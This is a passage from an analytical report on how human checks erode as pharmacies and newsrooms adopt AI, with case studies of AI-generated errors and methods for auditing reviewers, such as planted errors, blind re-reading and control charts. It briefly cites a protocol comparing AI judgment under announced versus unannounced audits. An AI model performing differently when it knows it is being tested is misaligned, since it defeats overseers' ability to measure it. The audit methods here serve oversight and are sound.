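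But clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, as Doctronic points out in its proposal. Eight sets of questions about the drug and the patient's health could be a better check than a rushed signature in a doctor's office. A useful trial would compare the AI with the ordinary renewal process, including cases where patients went without a renewal because they couldn't get an appointment, and would count harm as well as agreement.

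A physician's name will appear on the prescription at every stage, but in the later stages the physician may only have approved the protocol that the AI follows and may never have seen the patient's request.

The pharmacist then becomes the first person to see the renewal. Pharmacists can send any AI-generated renewal to a company physician, and the agreement requires these renewals to be labeled as AI-generated. The label might make pharmacists more careful, but a busy pharmacist might assume that the company's system has already caught anything serious. The people running the pilots have not yet published how often pharmacists intervene.

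### Why product verification went first

American pharmacies generally dropped human product verification before human order verification, although neither disappeared everywhere. Technicians, scanners and robots took over much of the matching of drugs to orders, while autoverification remained limited to selected orders. This sequence is not universal. Helsinki University Hospital, for example, did not have full order verification to begin with.

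The main reason is probably that matching a tablet to its label has a definite answer, so a cheap scanner can do the check and a researcher can measure the result. Whether a drug suits a patient depends on kidney function, other illnesses and sometimes things nobody has written down. Two competent pharmacists may disagree about it, which makes it harder to prove that a replacement is good enough.

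Leape, Cullen and colleagues (1999) found that when a pharmacist joined doctors' rounds in an intensive care unit, preventable injuries from ordering mistakes fell by 66%. Shifting pharmacists' time from inspecting packages to questioning orders could therefore make patients safer and also give pharmacists more interesting work. California required clinical pharmacists on the wards so that hospitals would use the time this way instead of cutting staff.

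This history counts against the prediction that checks protected by rules should last longest. Product verification was required and well documented, yet it was among the first checks to disappear. The documentation made the check easier to remove, because it let researchers compare pharmacists with their replacements and gave regulators grounds to change the rules.

AI weakens the main reason for this order because software can now attempt judgments that scanners could not. Utah's pilots remove the physician's review of each prescription but are meant to change the pharmacist's work as little as possible. A renewal could therefore reach the counter after a person has checked the tablets but before any physician has considered whether the patient should still be taking them.

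## Newsroom cases and surveys

Researchers in hospital pharmacies could recount the doses that a checker had passed, but hardly anyone rechecks news stories this way. Most of the evidence on AI in newsrooms comes from case reports, which begin when someone notices an error in print. These reports can show how a check failed, but not how often such checks fail or whether they failed less often before AI.

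### Copy desks before chatbots

Newspapers were cutting the people who check stories long before software could do the work. American newspapers employed 56,400 journalists in 2001 and 32,900 in 2015, a fall of 42%, according to MediaPost's *Newsroom Headcounts Fall Again*. Copy editors fared worst. Industry surveys reported by Poynter, a journalism institute, counted 10,676 of them in 2002 and 5,675 in 2012. Their numbers almost halved while reporting jobs fell 26%, so there were about 39% more reporters per copy editor by 2012. The count also included layout editors and online producers, so not all the lost jobs involved checking.

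When *The New York Times* abolished its copy desk in 2017, it invited more than 100 copy editors to apply for about 50 jobs (Bangor Daily News, 2017). The Times complained that its old editing system "is costly and slows us down," as quoted by The Outline. A staff memo described by Poynter (2017) made the remaining editors responsible for every aspect of a story. Some papers that had eliminated their copy desks earlier soon began rebuilding them because too many mistakes were appearing in print.

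Even where copy editing survived, editors could have little time for each story. A former Canadian Press editor told the Canadian Journalism Foundation about seven-hour night shifts in which as few as three people handled 120 to 150 stories, which left each person about eight to ten minutes per story.

The financial pressure continues. McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newspapers, lost 17% of its paid digital subscribers and 39% of its unique visitors in a year (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*). In September 2026 it cut up to 30% of the staff at some papers (Patton, 2026, *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*). The *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*). It now has one editor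 for eight reporters, compared with one for every four or five before. If the *Statesman* checks its stories less closely next year, the layoffs alone could explain it.

### McClatchy's rewritten stories

Before those layoffs, McClatchy had introduced a "content scaling agent" built on Anthropic's Claude. TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'* reports that an editor or reporter gives the tool a published story, and it produces a bullet-point summary, a video script or a new version for a chosen audience. The tool's instructions require a person to review the result before publication. A McClatchy vice president told staff in March 2026 that the company needed "more stories" and "more inventory."

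The following month, the *Sacramento Bee* used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against a politician. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters who had written the original story reviewed the new version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). After someone noticed the mistake, the paper removed the sentence without publishing a correction, which the magazine calls an apparent violation of McClatchy's policy.

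McClatchy disputes this. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said the journalists had confirmed the article was factual. He said the paper changed it because an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement.

McClatchy had added a check in this case rather than dropping one, but it had also added a new way to introduce errors. The people doing the check knew the reporting better than anyone. They may have skimmed, which would have made the check less thorough, or they may have seen what they remembered writing instead of what was on the page. Because no correction was published, outsiders who count published corrections would miss this case. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that the company also declined during contract talks to set a policy on correcting AI errors.

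According to The Stranger, editors usually review McClatchy's AI-compiled lists, which combine several published stories into one article, but the original writers usually don't. One list in the *Idaho Statesman* reported that a Boise brewery was closing, about four months after the paper had correctly reported that it would stay open. The co-owner says sales have since been down 20% to 50%, depending on the month, although the brewery's earlier announcement that it would close may have contributed.

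The writer of the earlier stories would probably have spotted the mistake at once, whereas an editor would have had to look for the later story. In this case the editor's check remained, but the author's was missing. Union members who examined dozens of these lists found errors in many of them, but they gave no count and were in a dispute with the company at the time.

That dispute was partly about whether human review should be a binding rule. In January 2026, McClatchy returned a draft contract after crossing out a sentence that required human editorial review of all AI-created content. It later tentatively agreed to human review of material generated from journalists' original reporting.

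### Machines that write the first draft

Cleveland.com, the website of Ohio's *Plain Dealer*, has kept two human checks on AI-written stories. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), reporters send their material to an "AI rewrite specialist," who drafts the story with an in-house version of ChatGPT. The specialist and the reporter then both check the draft, including the quotations, which the software is most likely to get wrong. They have the notes, so most mistakes should be easy to resolve.

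The editor who oversees the desk said in February 2026 that errors had come up but none had reached publication. The specialist had then been using the tool for only about six weeks. If the desk had produced 200 stories by that point, a clean record would still be consistent with an underlying error rate as high as 1.5%, and some errors may have gone unnoticed. The editor also described a substantial benefit, which was that reporters wrote as many stories as before and gained an extra day for reporting in the field.

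In September the site published a story under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor reviewed it. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, the trade publication Press Gazette's running list of AI failures, records that the site then moved the story to its "Express Desk," which uses AI tools and has staff review the results. The complaint was about the byline rather than the facts, but the byline implied that the reporter stood behind the story.

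Business Insider now publishes some stories without a reporter. In December 2025, about seven months after laying off a fifth of its staff, it began running AI-generated articles under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk." TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that human editors oversee them. The editor in chief argues that the tool suits short items that would gain little from more reporting. That is a good argument for a story about a lottery jackpot, since an editor can check the amount against the official figure in seconds. It is weaker for the obituaries of chief executives that the desk also produces, because an obituary contains many facts and the editor has no reporter to ask about them.

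Microsoft went further in 2020, when it ended the contracts of dozens of journalists who selected stories for its MSN site and replaced them with software. Within weeks, the software illustrated a story about one singer in the band Little Mix with a photograph of another. An editor choosing the picture would have had a fair chance of noticing the mistake, although checking faces was only a small part of the job.

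CNET's experience in 2023 comes closest to giving an error rate. Editors at the technology site had outlined 77 financial explainers, used AI to draft them, and then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. After someone pointed out errors in one explainer, CNET audited them all and corrected 41, or 53%. According to the editor in chief, only a small number needed substantial correction, and the other problems included transposed numbers, incomplete company names and vague wording.

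CNET's editors handled every draft and were supposed to catch such mistakes, so the human check remained but caught too few of them. It is impossible to tell how unusual 53% was without a similar audit of explainers written by people, and few newsrooms have ever rechecked every story of a given type.

### A supplement between two publishers

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist as described, according to an apology from the *Sun-Times* chief executive, which Logan quotes on a writers' forum. A freelancer had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells ready-made material to newspapers.

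Several organizations could have checked the list. King Features prohibited freelancers from creating content with AI, but it was unclear who at the company was responsible for editing this freelancer's work (Fortune, 2025). The *Inquirer* newsroom had no part in the supplement. The *Sun-Times* circulation department licensed it, according to the paper's statement in Popverse. A vice president at the paper's owner told 404 Media that the company had never reviewed King Features inserts because it assumed the supplier had an editorial process.

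Neither newsroom had been checking these inserts, so AI did not remove a check at either newspaper. The supplement passed between two organizations, and each could believe that the other had checked it. Sagan expected the same kind of shirking among guards, but here the people who could have checked worked for different employers. Money also discouraged checking. Telander, in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, quotes the chief executive's reason for continuing to print the inserts without investigating them: "Let's not sacrifice any revenue."

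Someone who searched for just three of the 15 books, chosen at random, would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one that was invented. The *Sun-Times* now requires licensed content to meet the paper's editorial standards.

Opinion pages have a similar gap. Tobitt describes an apparently AI-generated writer whom Canadian outlets published more than two dozen times. The writer's earlier bylines elsewhere had reassured the editor of one outlet, who later called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential."

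### Quotations that nobody compared with the source

On 14 April 2026, *The New York Times* quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre attacking "turncoats" who had switched parties. He had not said it; an AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The next day, a reader questioned the quotation in a reply to the reporter on social media, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May.

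According to the correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." It does not mention an editor. Editors ordinarily ask whether a quotation is plausible and clear, and this one was. Only the reporter was expected to compare it with the speech, and no one did. By the definitions used here, the check was abolished for this quotation without anyone deciding to abolish it.

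Ars Technica, a technology site, retracted an article in February 2026 for the same reason. Its reporter, who was ill while working on the story, pasted a source's blog post into ChatGPT. The chatbot's paraphrases ended up in his notes as quotations, and he did not compare them with the original. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) describes the case as apparently isolated. The site already prohibited AI-generated material unless it was clearly labeled. It has since also prohibited using AI to extract or summarize anything attributed to a named source, which leaves reporters to do and check that work themselves.

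A reader also caught copied text in a *Times* book review. The freelancer who wrote it had used an AI tool that inserted passages from a *Guardian* review of the same book, and he did not notice.

More editing would not necessarily have caught these errors. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes a book that still contained 26 faulty quotations after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. An editor who never opens the source has almost no chance of finding an invented quotation. Any additional reviewer needs to check quotations against the original, as a magazine fact-checker does.

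In 2025, Wired published an article by "Margaux Blanchard," a freelancer who seems not to have existed, and later called the story an AI fabrication. The magazine admitted that the piece had not gone through a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. This is the clearest case here of a missing second reviewer. But the AI fabrication came from the contributor, and Wired gave no sign that its own use of AI had led anyone to skip the checks.

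### Newsrooms that keep or add a check

Reuters uses AI heavily but still requires its journalists to verify any AI-generated claim before publication. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi compared its public documents with those of the BBC and *The Guardian* in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*. Reuters can publish some financial alerts within six to eight seconds. Anyone checking an alert in that time could verify a figure or two at most. That may be enough for a company's reported profit, since traders notice a wrong number almost immediately. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi warn that mistakes in political or investigative stories can take months or years to surface.

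The BBC requires a journalist to review and approve every AI-assisted story before publication. One of its tools rewrites local stories in the BBC's style, a job that takes a person about 30 minutes. If the tool did this instantly and a journalist spent 10 minutes checking the result, the BBC would save 20 minutes a story. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call this checking time a "verification tax," and a tool is worth using only if checking takes less time than the tool saves. Their evidence comes from policies and other public documents, so it shows which checks these organizations require but not how carefully staff do them.

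Rules and safeguards do not always prevent errors. The Danish newspaper Politiken required human approval, but in 2025 it published an AI-written fact box full of errors. It admitted that nobody had properly carried out the check. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite safeguards when the Daily Beast tested AI for writing 150-word summaries.

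AI has also led newsrooms to add checks. Cleveland.com has tried software that gives reporters feedback on their drafts, which adds a check if a person still edits the story afterwards. The *Ottawa Citizen*, one of the Canadian papers that published work by the apparently invented writer, now requires new opinion contributors to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photo. This should stop most invented authors, but it is also likely to turn away genuine writers who live far from Ottawa.

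### What journalists report in surveys

The available survey figures mostly cover how often journalists use AI, not how common checking is. The Reuters Institute surveyed about 1,000 British journalists in 2024 and published the results in 2025. Ten percent used AI at least monthly for "generating first drafts of text articles," and 12% for "fact-checking/verification/source assessment."

A 2026 survey by Cision, a public relations software company, gives a much higher figure. According to Press Gazette (2026), 43% of journalists used AI for "research and fact-checking," and only 21% did not use AI at all, down from 33% a year earlier. AI use has grown, but the wording could explain much of the gap. Cision counted research and fact-checking together, and 22% of journalists in the British survey used AI for story research. The British figures also count only people who used AI for a task at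 least once a month.

Both figures describe journalists using AI to check facts, so they don't measure how often journalists check what AI tells them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true and accepts the answer would count as a fact-checker in either survey. It would be more useful to ask journalists, of the last ten AI outputs they used in stories, how many they had compared with the original source. They might still overstate how often they check, so researchers would need to compare the answers with a sample of stories.

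There is no good figure for how often journalists follow newsroom policies either. Journalists at Ars Technica, Politiken and the Danish paper Berlingske all broke their newsrooms' rules, but these cases can't show the rate of compliance because only violations make news. A lack of skills may be part of the problem. In a 2026 survey of newsrooms in 86 countries, 61% of respondents reported a lack of technical skills or AI expertise (Mayhew 2026, *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*).

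### Whether the second person goes first

The cases are mixed in whether they had an editor or fact-checker. They should mostly have had neither if AI adoption usually left the author as the only checker.

| Case | Check the publisher relied on | Whose check was missing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, 2020 | Editors choosing stories and pictures | Second person | Replaced by a machine |
| CNET, 2023 | Editors reworking AI drafts | Nobody's | Probably thinned |
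| Wired, 2025 | Fact-check and senior edit | Second person | Abolished for one story |
| Summer reading list, 2025 | The supplier's editing | Second person | None, as the papers had never checked |
| McClatchy lists | An editor | Original authors | Abolished, if authors used to approve such summaries |
| Business Insider briefs | An editor | Author | Replaced by a machine |
| *New York Times* quotation, 2026 | The reporter | Author | Abolished for one quotation |
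| McClatchy rewrites, 2026 | The original reporters | Nobody's | Possibly thinned |

Review by a second person often disappeared first, but mainly before generative AI, when newspapers cut copy editors faster than reporters. In the newer cases, the author's own check is missing about as often as the second person's review, either because the reporter trusted a machine's summary or because there was no reporter. This fits the prediction that checks leaving no record disappear early, since nobody logs whether a reporter has reopened a speech to confirm a quotation.

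In one recent case, a reporter seems to work nearly alone. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reports that this person writes more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to write and check each one, and any editor would have to keep the same pace.

How cases come to light also distorts the pattern. Tobitt's list has just over 30 entries, some of them from readers' tips, and it favors errors that people outside the newsroom can recognize, such as invented books or a chatbot's reply left in the text. About a third of the entries involve outsiders who deceived editors, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a newsroom adopts AI itself.

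Published mistakes can make second readers look rarer than they are, because a mistake that an editor catches before publication rarely becomes a scandal. Suppose 1,000 draft stories each contain an invented quotation, half of them get a second reader, and that reader catches 80% of the inventions. The newsrooms would publish 500 inventions that had no second reader and 100 that did. Someone who studied only the published cases would find no second reader in 83% of them, compared with 50% of all the drafts, and might conclude that newsrooms had given up the practice. If the second readers never opened the sources and caught only 10% of the inventions, the share would be 53%, close to the true 50%.

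The publishers' own explanations bias the evidence in the opposite direction. An employer has more reason to blame one reporter for breaking a rule, as the *Times* and Ars Technica did, than to mention that nobody else checked the story. Wired's admission is unusual. Stories may therefore lack a second reader more often than corrections and editors' notes suggest. To find out whether AI is making second readers rarer, researchers would need a random sample of stories from before and after adoption, with a record of who compared each one with its sources.

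## Tests an organization can run on its own checks

Outsiders rarely get the records that would show how an organization's checks have changed, but the organization can create those records itself. It can first count the checks that people perform, then test how many errors those checks catch.

### Counting the checks people perform

The count should come from logs or observation, since a written policy shows only what is supposed to happen. Organizations usually start by measuring coverage, the share of items that a person checked, but this misses thinning. Suppose a reviewer signs off every item, spending six minutes on each before an AI tool arrives and two minutes afterwards. Coverage stays at 100%, but on Lijo's search curve, with an average of five minutes to find an error, the catch rate falls from 70% to 33%.

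Time per item would reveal that change if it counted only time spent working, not waiting. In the open-source reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, waits grew longer while reviewers wrote fewer comments, so a manager who took the longer waits as a sign of care would have thought the reviewers were becoming more thorough. An organization can calculate an upper limit on working time without monitoring software. For example, someone who approves 60 changes in a day, with three hours free for reviewing, spends at most three minutes on each, on average.

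Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest tracking how often reviewers override the machine or escalate a case. Like an approval rate, an override rate is ambiguous. Reviewers who override 5% of a tool's answers may be catching all of its mistakes or only a quarter of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about high correction rates and recommends reading individual cases as well. In *Human review*, the UK data protection regulator (ICO) tells organizations to log the reason for each override, which would at least distinguish factual corrections from formatting changes.

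Interpreting a long run of approvals requires a similar calculation. If 30% of items deserve an objection, a careful reviewer has less than a 0.1% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. If only 5% deserve one, the chance is 36%. A long run is therefore a reason to re-read some of the items, but it doesn't prove that nobody looked. Yu and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers and showing them their own approval trends next to data on later defects.

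Software that analyzes the wording of comments is a poor substitute. In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues trained a model to tell a reviewer's later comments from earlier ones. When the model labeled a comment as late, it was right 64% of the time, while labeling every comment as late would have been right 55% of the time. Even a perfect model of this kind would detect a change in style, which may be unrelated to missed errors.

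### Seeded errors

An organization can measure its checkers' catch rate directly by planting a known number of errors in the work they check. Many airports do this with threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture.

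*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million tests that added pictures of prohibited items to the X-ray images viewed by 728 screeners at a European airport. It compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the added pictures also found more of the real items, so the scores are useful. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the pictures.

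Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they learned to recognize the stored pictures. As average scores approached 90%, the differences between screeners shrank, so it took more tests to tell them apart. A moderately reliable score required 93 tests per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A highly reliable score would have required 728 in the last half-year, and no screener took that many.

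A testing programme can run without anyone learning much from it, as American airport screening shows. In 2015, screeners missed weapons and explosives in nearly all of an undercover team's tests, according to Truthout. American airports had been using added pictures for years, but the US Government Accountability Office, GAO (2016), found that software problems had kept some airports' results out of the national database and that officials did not systematically analyze test results for national trends.

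How many errors to plant depends on how small a change the organization wants to notice. To compare catch rates of p₁ and p₂ in two periods, each period needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

seeded errors, where p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. Telling a 90% catch rate from a 70% one takes 62 seeded errors per period, and telling 90% from 80% takes 199.

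A dozen seeded defects are far too few to estimate a check's catch rate precisely. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor found 10 of 12, which is consistent with a true catch rate from 55% to 95%. In the other two cases, the AI service lacked capacity and returned no report. An organization should count such cases as misses if the item would have gone through unchecked in real work.

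The seeded errors also need clean items alongside them, because a checker who rejects everything will find every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on AI-written research code, with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The checks stopped 64 of the defects, but when one AI reviewer was removed, most of the defects got through. Removing one layer at a time shows what each adds to the others. The AI models that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean changes, although most of those objections pointed to real weaknesses.

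That test also recorded why the AI reviewer rejected each defective item. In 44 of 46 cases, it named the planted defect. A checker who rejects a faulty item for an unrelated reason might let the same fault through next time.

Other organizations could adapt the method. A screening programme could add old mammograms with known cancers to a radiologist's list, and a software team could submit changes with planted bugs. A pharmacy could put the wrong tablets in a vial, and a news desk could alter a quotation in a draft. These errors are more dangerous than a picture on an airport screen because they could reach a patient or a reader. Someone who isn't doing the checking has to keep a list of them, and the system has to keep them from being released even if the checker approves them.

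When people check work that an AI tool has already checked, the planted errors should include some that the tool missed. Otherwise the tool will flag most of them, and the test will mainly measure whether people respond to warnings. The British mammogram readers who overlooked so many of the cancers the AI missed would probably have done much better on cancers it had marked.

### Blind re-reading

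Seeded errors cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. To look for others, an organization can draw a random sample of finished items and have someone recheck them. Lijo's measure of escaped errors relies on a blind audit after the work is done. The person rechecking should not see the original verdict or know whether an AI tool cleared the item.

The sample must include items that the tool cleared and no person read, such as the low-risk mammograms under the Córdoba procedure.

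Suppose a check covers 20,000 items in a quarter and finds 160 errors. A re-reader examines 2,000 of the items that passed and finds 4 more errors, which implies about 40 among all the items that passed. If the re-reader catches only 80% of errors, as measured with seeded ones, the true number is nearer 50. The catch rate of the original check is then

160 / (160 + 50) = 76%.

This estimate is based on only four errors. Allowing for chance, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 92%, so the organization would need several quarters of data to notice a moderate decline.

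A sample with no errors can also be misleading. If a machine cleared 90,000 items and a check of 600 finds no errors, that result is still consistent with as many as 450 errors among the 90,000.

Sampling risky items more heavily makes better use of the re-reader's time. If a team re-reads 500 of its 2,000 high-risk items and 500 of its 18,000 low-risk ones, each high-risk error it finds represents 4 errors and each low-risk error represents 36, so a single low-risk error can change the estimate a lot. The ICO expects organizations to document the sampling method, the sample size and the acceptable error rate, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

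### Estimating what two checkers both missed

When two people check the same items separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose one finds 80 errors, the other finds 75, and 60 errors appear on both lists. The checker with 80 found 60 of the other's 75, or 80% of them. If that checker also found 80% of all the errors, the total is

80 × 75 / 60 = 100.

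Between them, the checkers found 95 different errors (80 + 75 − 60), so both missed about 5. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With these numbers, the count of missed errors could range from 0 to about 11 by chance alone.

The method takes little extra work where double reading already exists, but it assumes that an error one checker missed is no harder for the other to find. Suppose there are 20 more errors that neither person could recognize. They appear on neither list, so the estimate stays at 100 when the true total is 120. The checkers have missed 25 errors, but the method estimates that they missed 5. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when some errors are harder to find than others or when one checker has seen the other's answers. If the two checkers specialize in different kinds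 of error, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

AI reviewers can all miss the same bug. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed short functions that each contained one planted bug. It found textbook bugs in every run. But one function used the wrong interpolation method, and in all five runs Claude objected to something else and called the method correct. If two runs each found the same four of five bugs, the formula would give a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 bugs, implying that none had been missed.

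An organization can plant known errors to test whether two checkers' misses are unrelated. If each checker catches 80% of the planted errors and their misses are unrelated, both should miss the same error about 4 times in 100. If both miss 12 in 100 instead, the real number of missed errors is probably well above any estimate that assumes unrelated misses.

### How many clean audits justify dropping a check

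Lijo's threshold q†, the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves, leads to a rule for dropping a check. The organization has to show that the error rate among items reaching the check is below q†. If the true rate were exactly q†, the chance of auditing k random items and finding no errors would be (1 − q†)ᵏ. This chance falls to 5% when

k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†), or about 3/q†.

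In Lijo's example, q† is about 0.85%, so the rule requires 352 clean audits. With a threshold of 0.05%, it requires about 6,000.

Many good tools would fail this test. A tool with an error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, has only a 24% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. The organization could instead plan from the start for about 560 audits and allow one error. If the auditor catches only 80% of errors, the error-free test requires 441 audits instead of 352.

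A new model version restarts the count because the audited drafts came from the old version, and the new one may make different mistakes. A new kind of work also restarts it. At two audits per working day, 352 audits would take more than eight months. If the supplier replaced the model every four months, the team would need to do more than four audits per working day to finish before each replacement.

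A team can shorten the wait by testing the new version on old tasks with known answers. This quickly reveals many problems, but the new version may still fail on tasks outside that set.

After dropping a check, the organization can compare the time it saves with the extra errors that escape. Lijo divides the time saved per item by the extra errors per item to find the break-even point. A change that saves 18 minutes per item but lets through three more errors per 100 items is worthwhile only if an escaped error does less harm than losing 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes.

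### Testing people with the tool switched off

An organization that counts on its staff to take over when an AI tool fails should test them without it. Gan and Gan propose using cases that the staff have not seen and whose answers someone else has established. If naturally occurring faulty cases are too rare, the organization can use seeded errors. The cases should resemble the work staff would face in a real failure. That work may be unfamiliar if the tool failed because the work had changed.

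The test records both the hit rate, which is the share of faulty cases that people reject, and the false-alarm rate, the share of clean cases that they reject. Gan and Gan combine the two in a standard measure of how well people tell faulty cases from clean ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. These results come from their model of an organization with a moderately good tool:

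| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool off | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 |
| Tool off, people more suspicious | 78.9% | 20% | 1.645 |
| Tool on | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 |

The rise from 50.0% to 78.9% happened only because people became more willing to reject things, not because they became more skilled. Rejecting more may be sensible in an emergency, as long as the organization can handle the extra false alarms.

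In this model, the squares of d′ from independent sources add up. People alone contribute 2.71 and the tool 6.25, totaling 8.96. The organization can therefore test the tool alone on the same cases and predict how well people should do with its help. If they catch 84% of errors instead of the predicted 91%, at the same false-alarm rate, they may be deferring to the tool or missing the same errors it misses. Part of the shortfall could also occur because the tool gives only a pass or a fail. Repeating the tool's test on new cases can reveal a silent failure, in which the tool still runs but has become worse at finding errors.

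With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. This is precise enough to show that staff who catch 50% of errors are well short of a 90% requirement, but not to detect the loss of skill that Gan and Gan's model predicts over a single period. To detect that loss, an organization would have to pool results from many people, use more cases or wait longer between tests.

Staff also need some skill to spare if retraining is slow. If they lose 10% of their trained capability each month and new training first helps in the fourth month, they need to start about 37% above the minimum to stay above it until then.

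To keep an active license, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Every operator also takes an annual test. Gan and Gan suggest a similar arrangement for people who check work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervision for anyone who falls behind. The organization would have to record how much unaided checking each person does. American aviation regulators encouraged pilots to fly manually, but government auditors later found that the regulators could not tell how often pilots did so.

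### Charting the errors that escape

A control chart plots escaped errors over time and separates unusual months from ordinary variation. If an average of 9 errors escape each month and the amount of work is steady, the usual upper limit is 9 + 3 × √9 = 18. The organization should investigate any month with 19 or more errors. If the volume of work changes, the chart should show errors per item.

Such a chart responds slowly to moderate changes. If the true average rose by half, to 13.5 errors, only about one month in eleven would exceed the limit. If it doubled to 18, the chart would take two or three months on average to signal it. A chart that adds up small excesses from month to month would detect a lasting rise sooner.

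The errors also take time to surface. The chart should assign each one to the month when it passed the check, so recent months will always look better than they were. For a screening programme waiting for interval cancers, this can affect the last two years of the chart. Blind re-reading results arrive much sooner and can go on a separate chart.

The count must come from somewhere other than the check, such as customer complaints, corrections or incident reports.

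### Objections to testing

These tests take time from people who are already short of it. A team that handles 200 items a quarter could not reasonably plant 62 errors among them. It could pool its results with similar teams, or plant 20 errors per period and detect only a large drop in the catch rate, such as from 90% to 50%. For low-stakes work where errors are quick and inexpensive to fix, even that may take more effort than the errors justify, and simple counts may be enough.

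Managers and staff may also game the tests. Colleagues can warn each other about a planted error, and a manager who runs the tests has a reason to make them easy. A later GAO review of American airport security, described by HSToday, found that covert tests by a separate inspection office gave sound results, while the quality of tests run by officials at the airports was doubtful. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the errors and hold the list. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, compares performance under neutral instructions and under instructions that announce an audit. The same comparison would work for human reviewers. If they catch 90% of errors when they know they are being tested and 70% otherwise, the lower figure is the better guide to their ordinary work.

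Staff may resent an employer for trying to trick them, especially if a bad score has consequences. European rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. An organization can reduce resentment by telling people in advance that it plants errors, giving feedback at once and publishing results only for the team. Sixty-two errors shared among a dozen people are too few to judge anyone individually anyway. Staff may also welcome the feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that real threats are so rare that, without planted ones, screeners would hardly ever learn how well they are doing.

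The most serious problem is that planted errors may be unlike real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search a screen for rare letters. Adding trials that contained a known target, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. But when all the added targets were one letter, the students got no better at finding the other letter. Planting errors may improve a check only for errors like the planted ones. The measured catch rate could rise while people keep missing other kinds.

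Buser and colleagues point out a related danger in airport tests. A screener who reports a threat and learns that it was not a test may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

Using past mistakes makes the test more realistic. Eleven of the 65 defects in the astrophysics test came from objections that the AI reviewer had raised during actual research. But known mistakes leave out those that nobody has noticed, so an organization also needs blind re-reading, ideally by someone with better evidence than the original checker had.

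### A plan for one team

Suppose a team of 12 developers submits about 1,600 pull requests a quarter, close to the per-person rate at the company that He and colleagues studied. An AI reviewer reads every change and a colleague then approves it. The team wants to know whether colleagues still catch what the AI misses. It also wants to stop human review of changes to an internal reporting tool, which make up about 400 of the 1,600. A bug in that tool costs about as much as an error in Lijo's example, so q† is 0.85%. An engineer from another team plants the bugs and draws the samples.

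| Test | Size and timing | Time needed | Result that calls for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count coverage, written comments, working time and approval runs | Monthly, from logs | Little, once automated | Fewer written comments or less time per change, with coverage unchanged |
| Plant bugs that the AI has cleared, and record objections to clean changes | 62 bugs a quarter, about 4% of changes | 31 hours a quarter | 47 or fewer caught, after 56 the quarter before |
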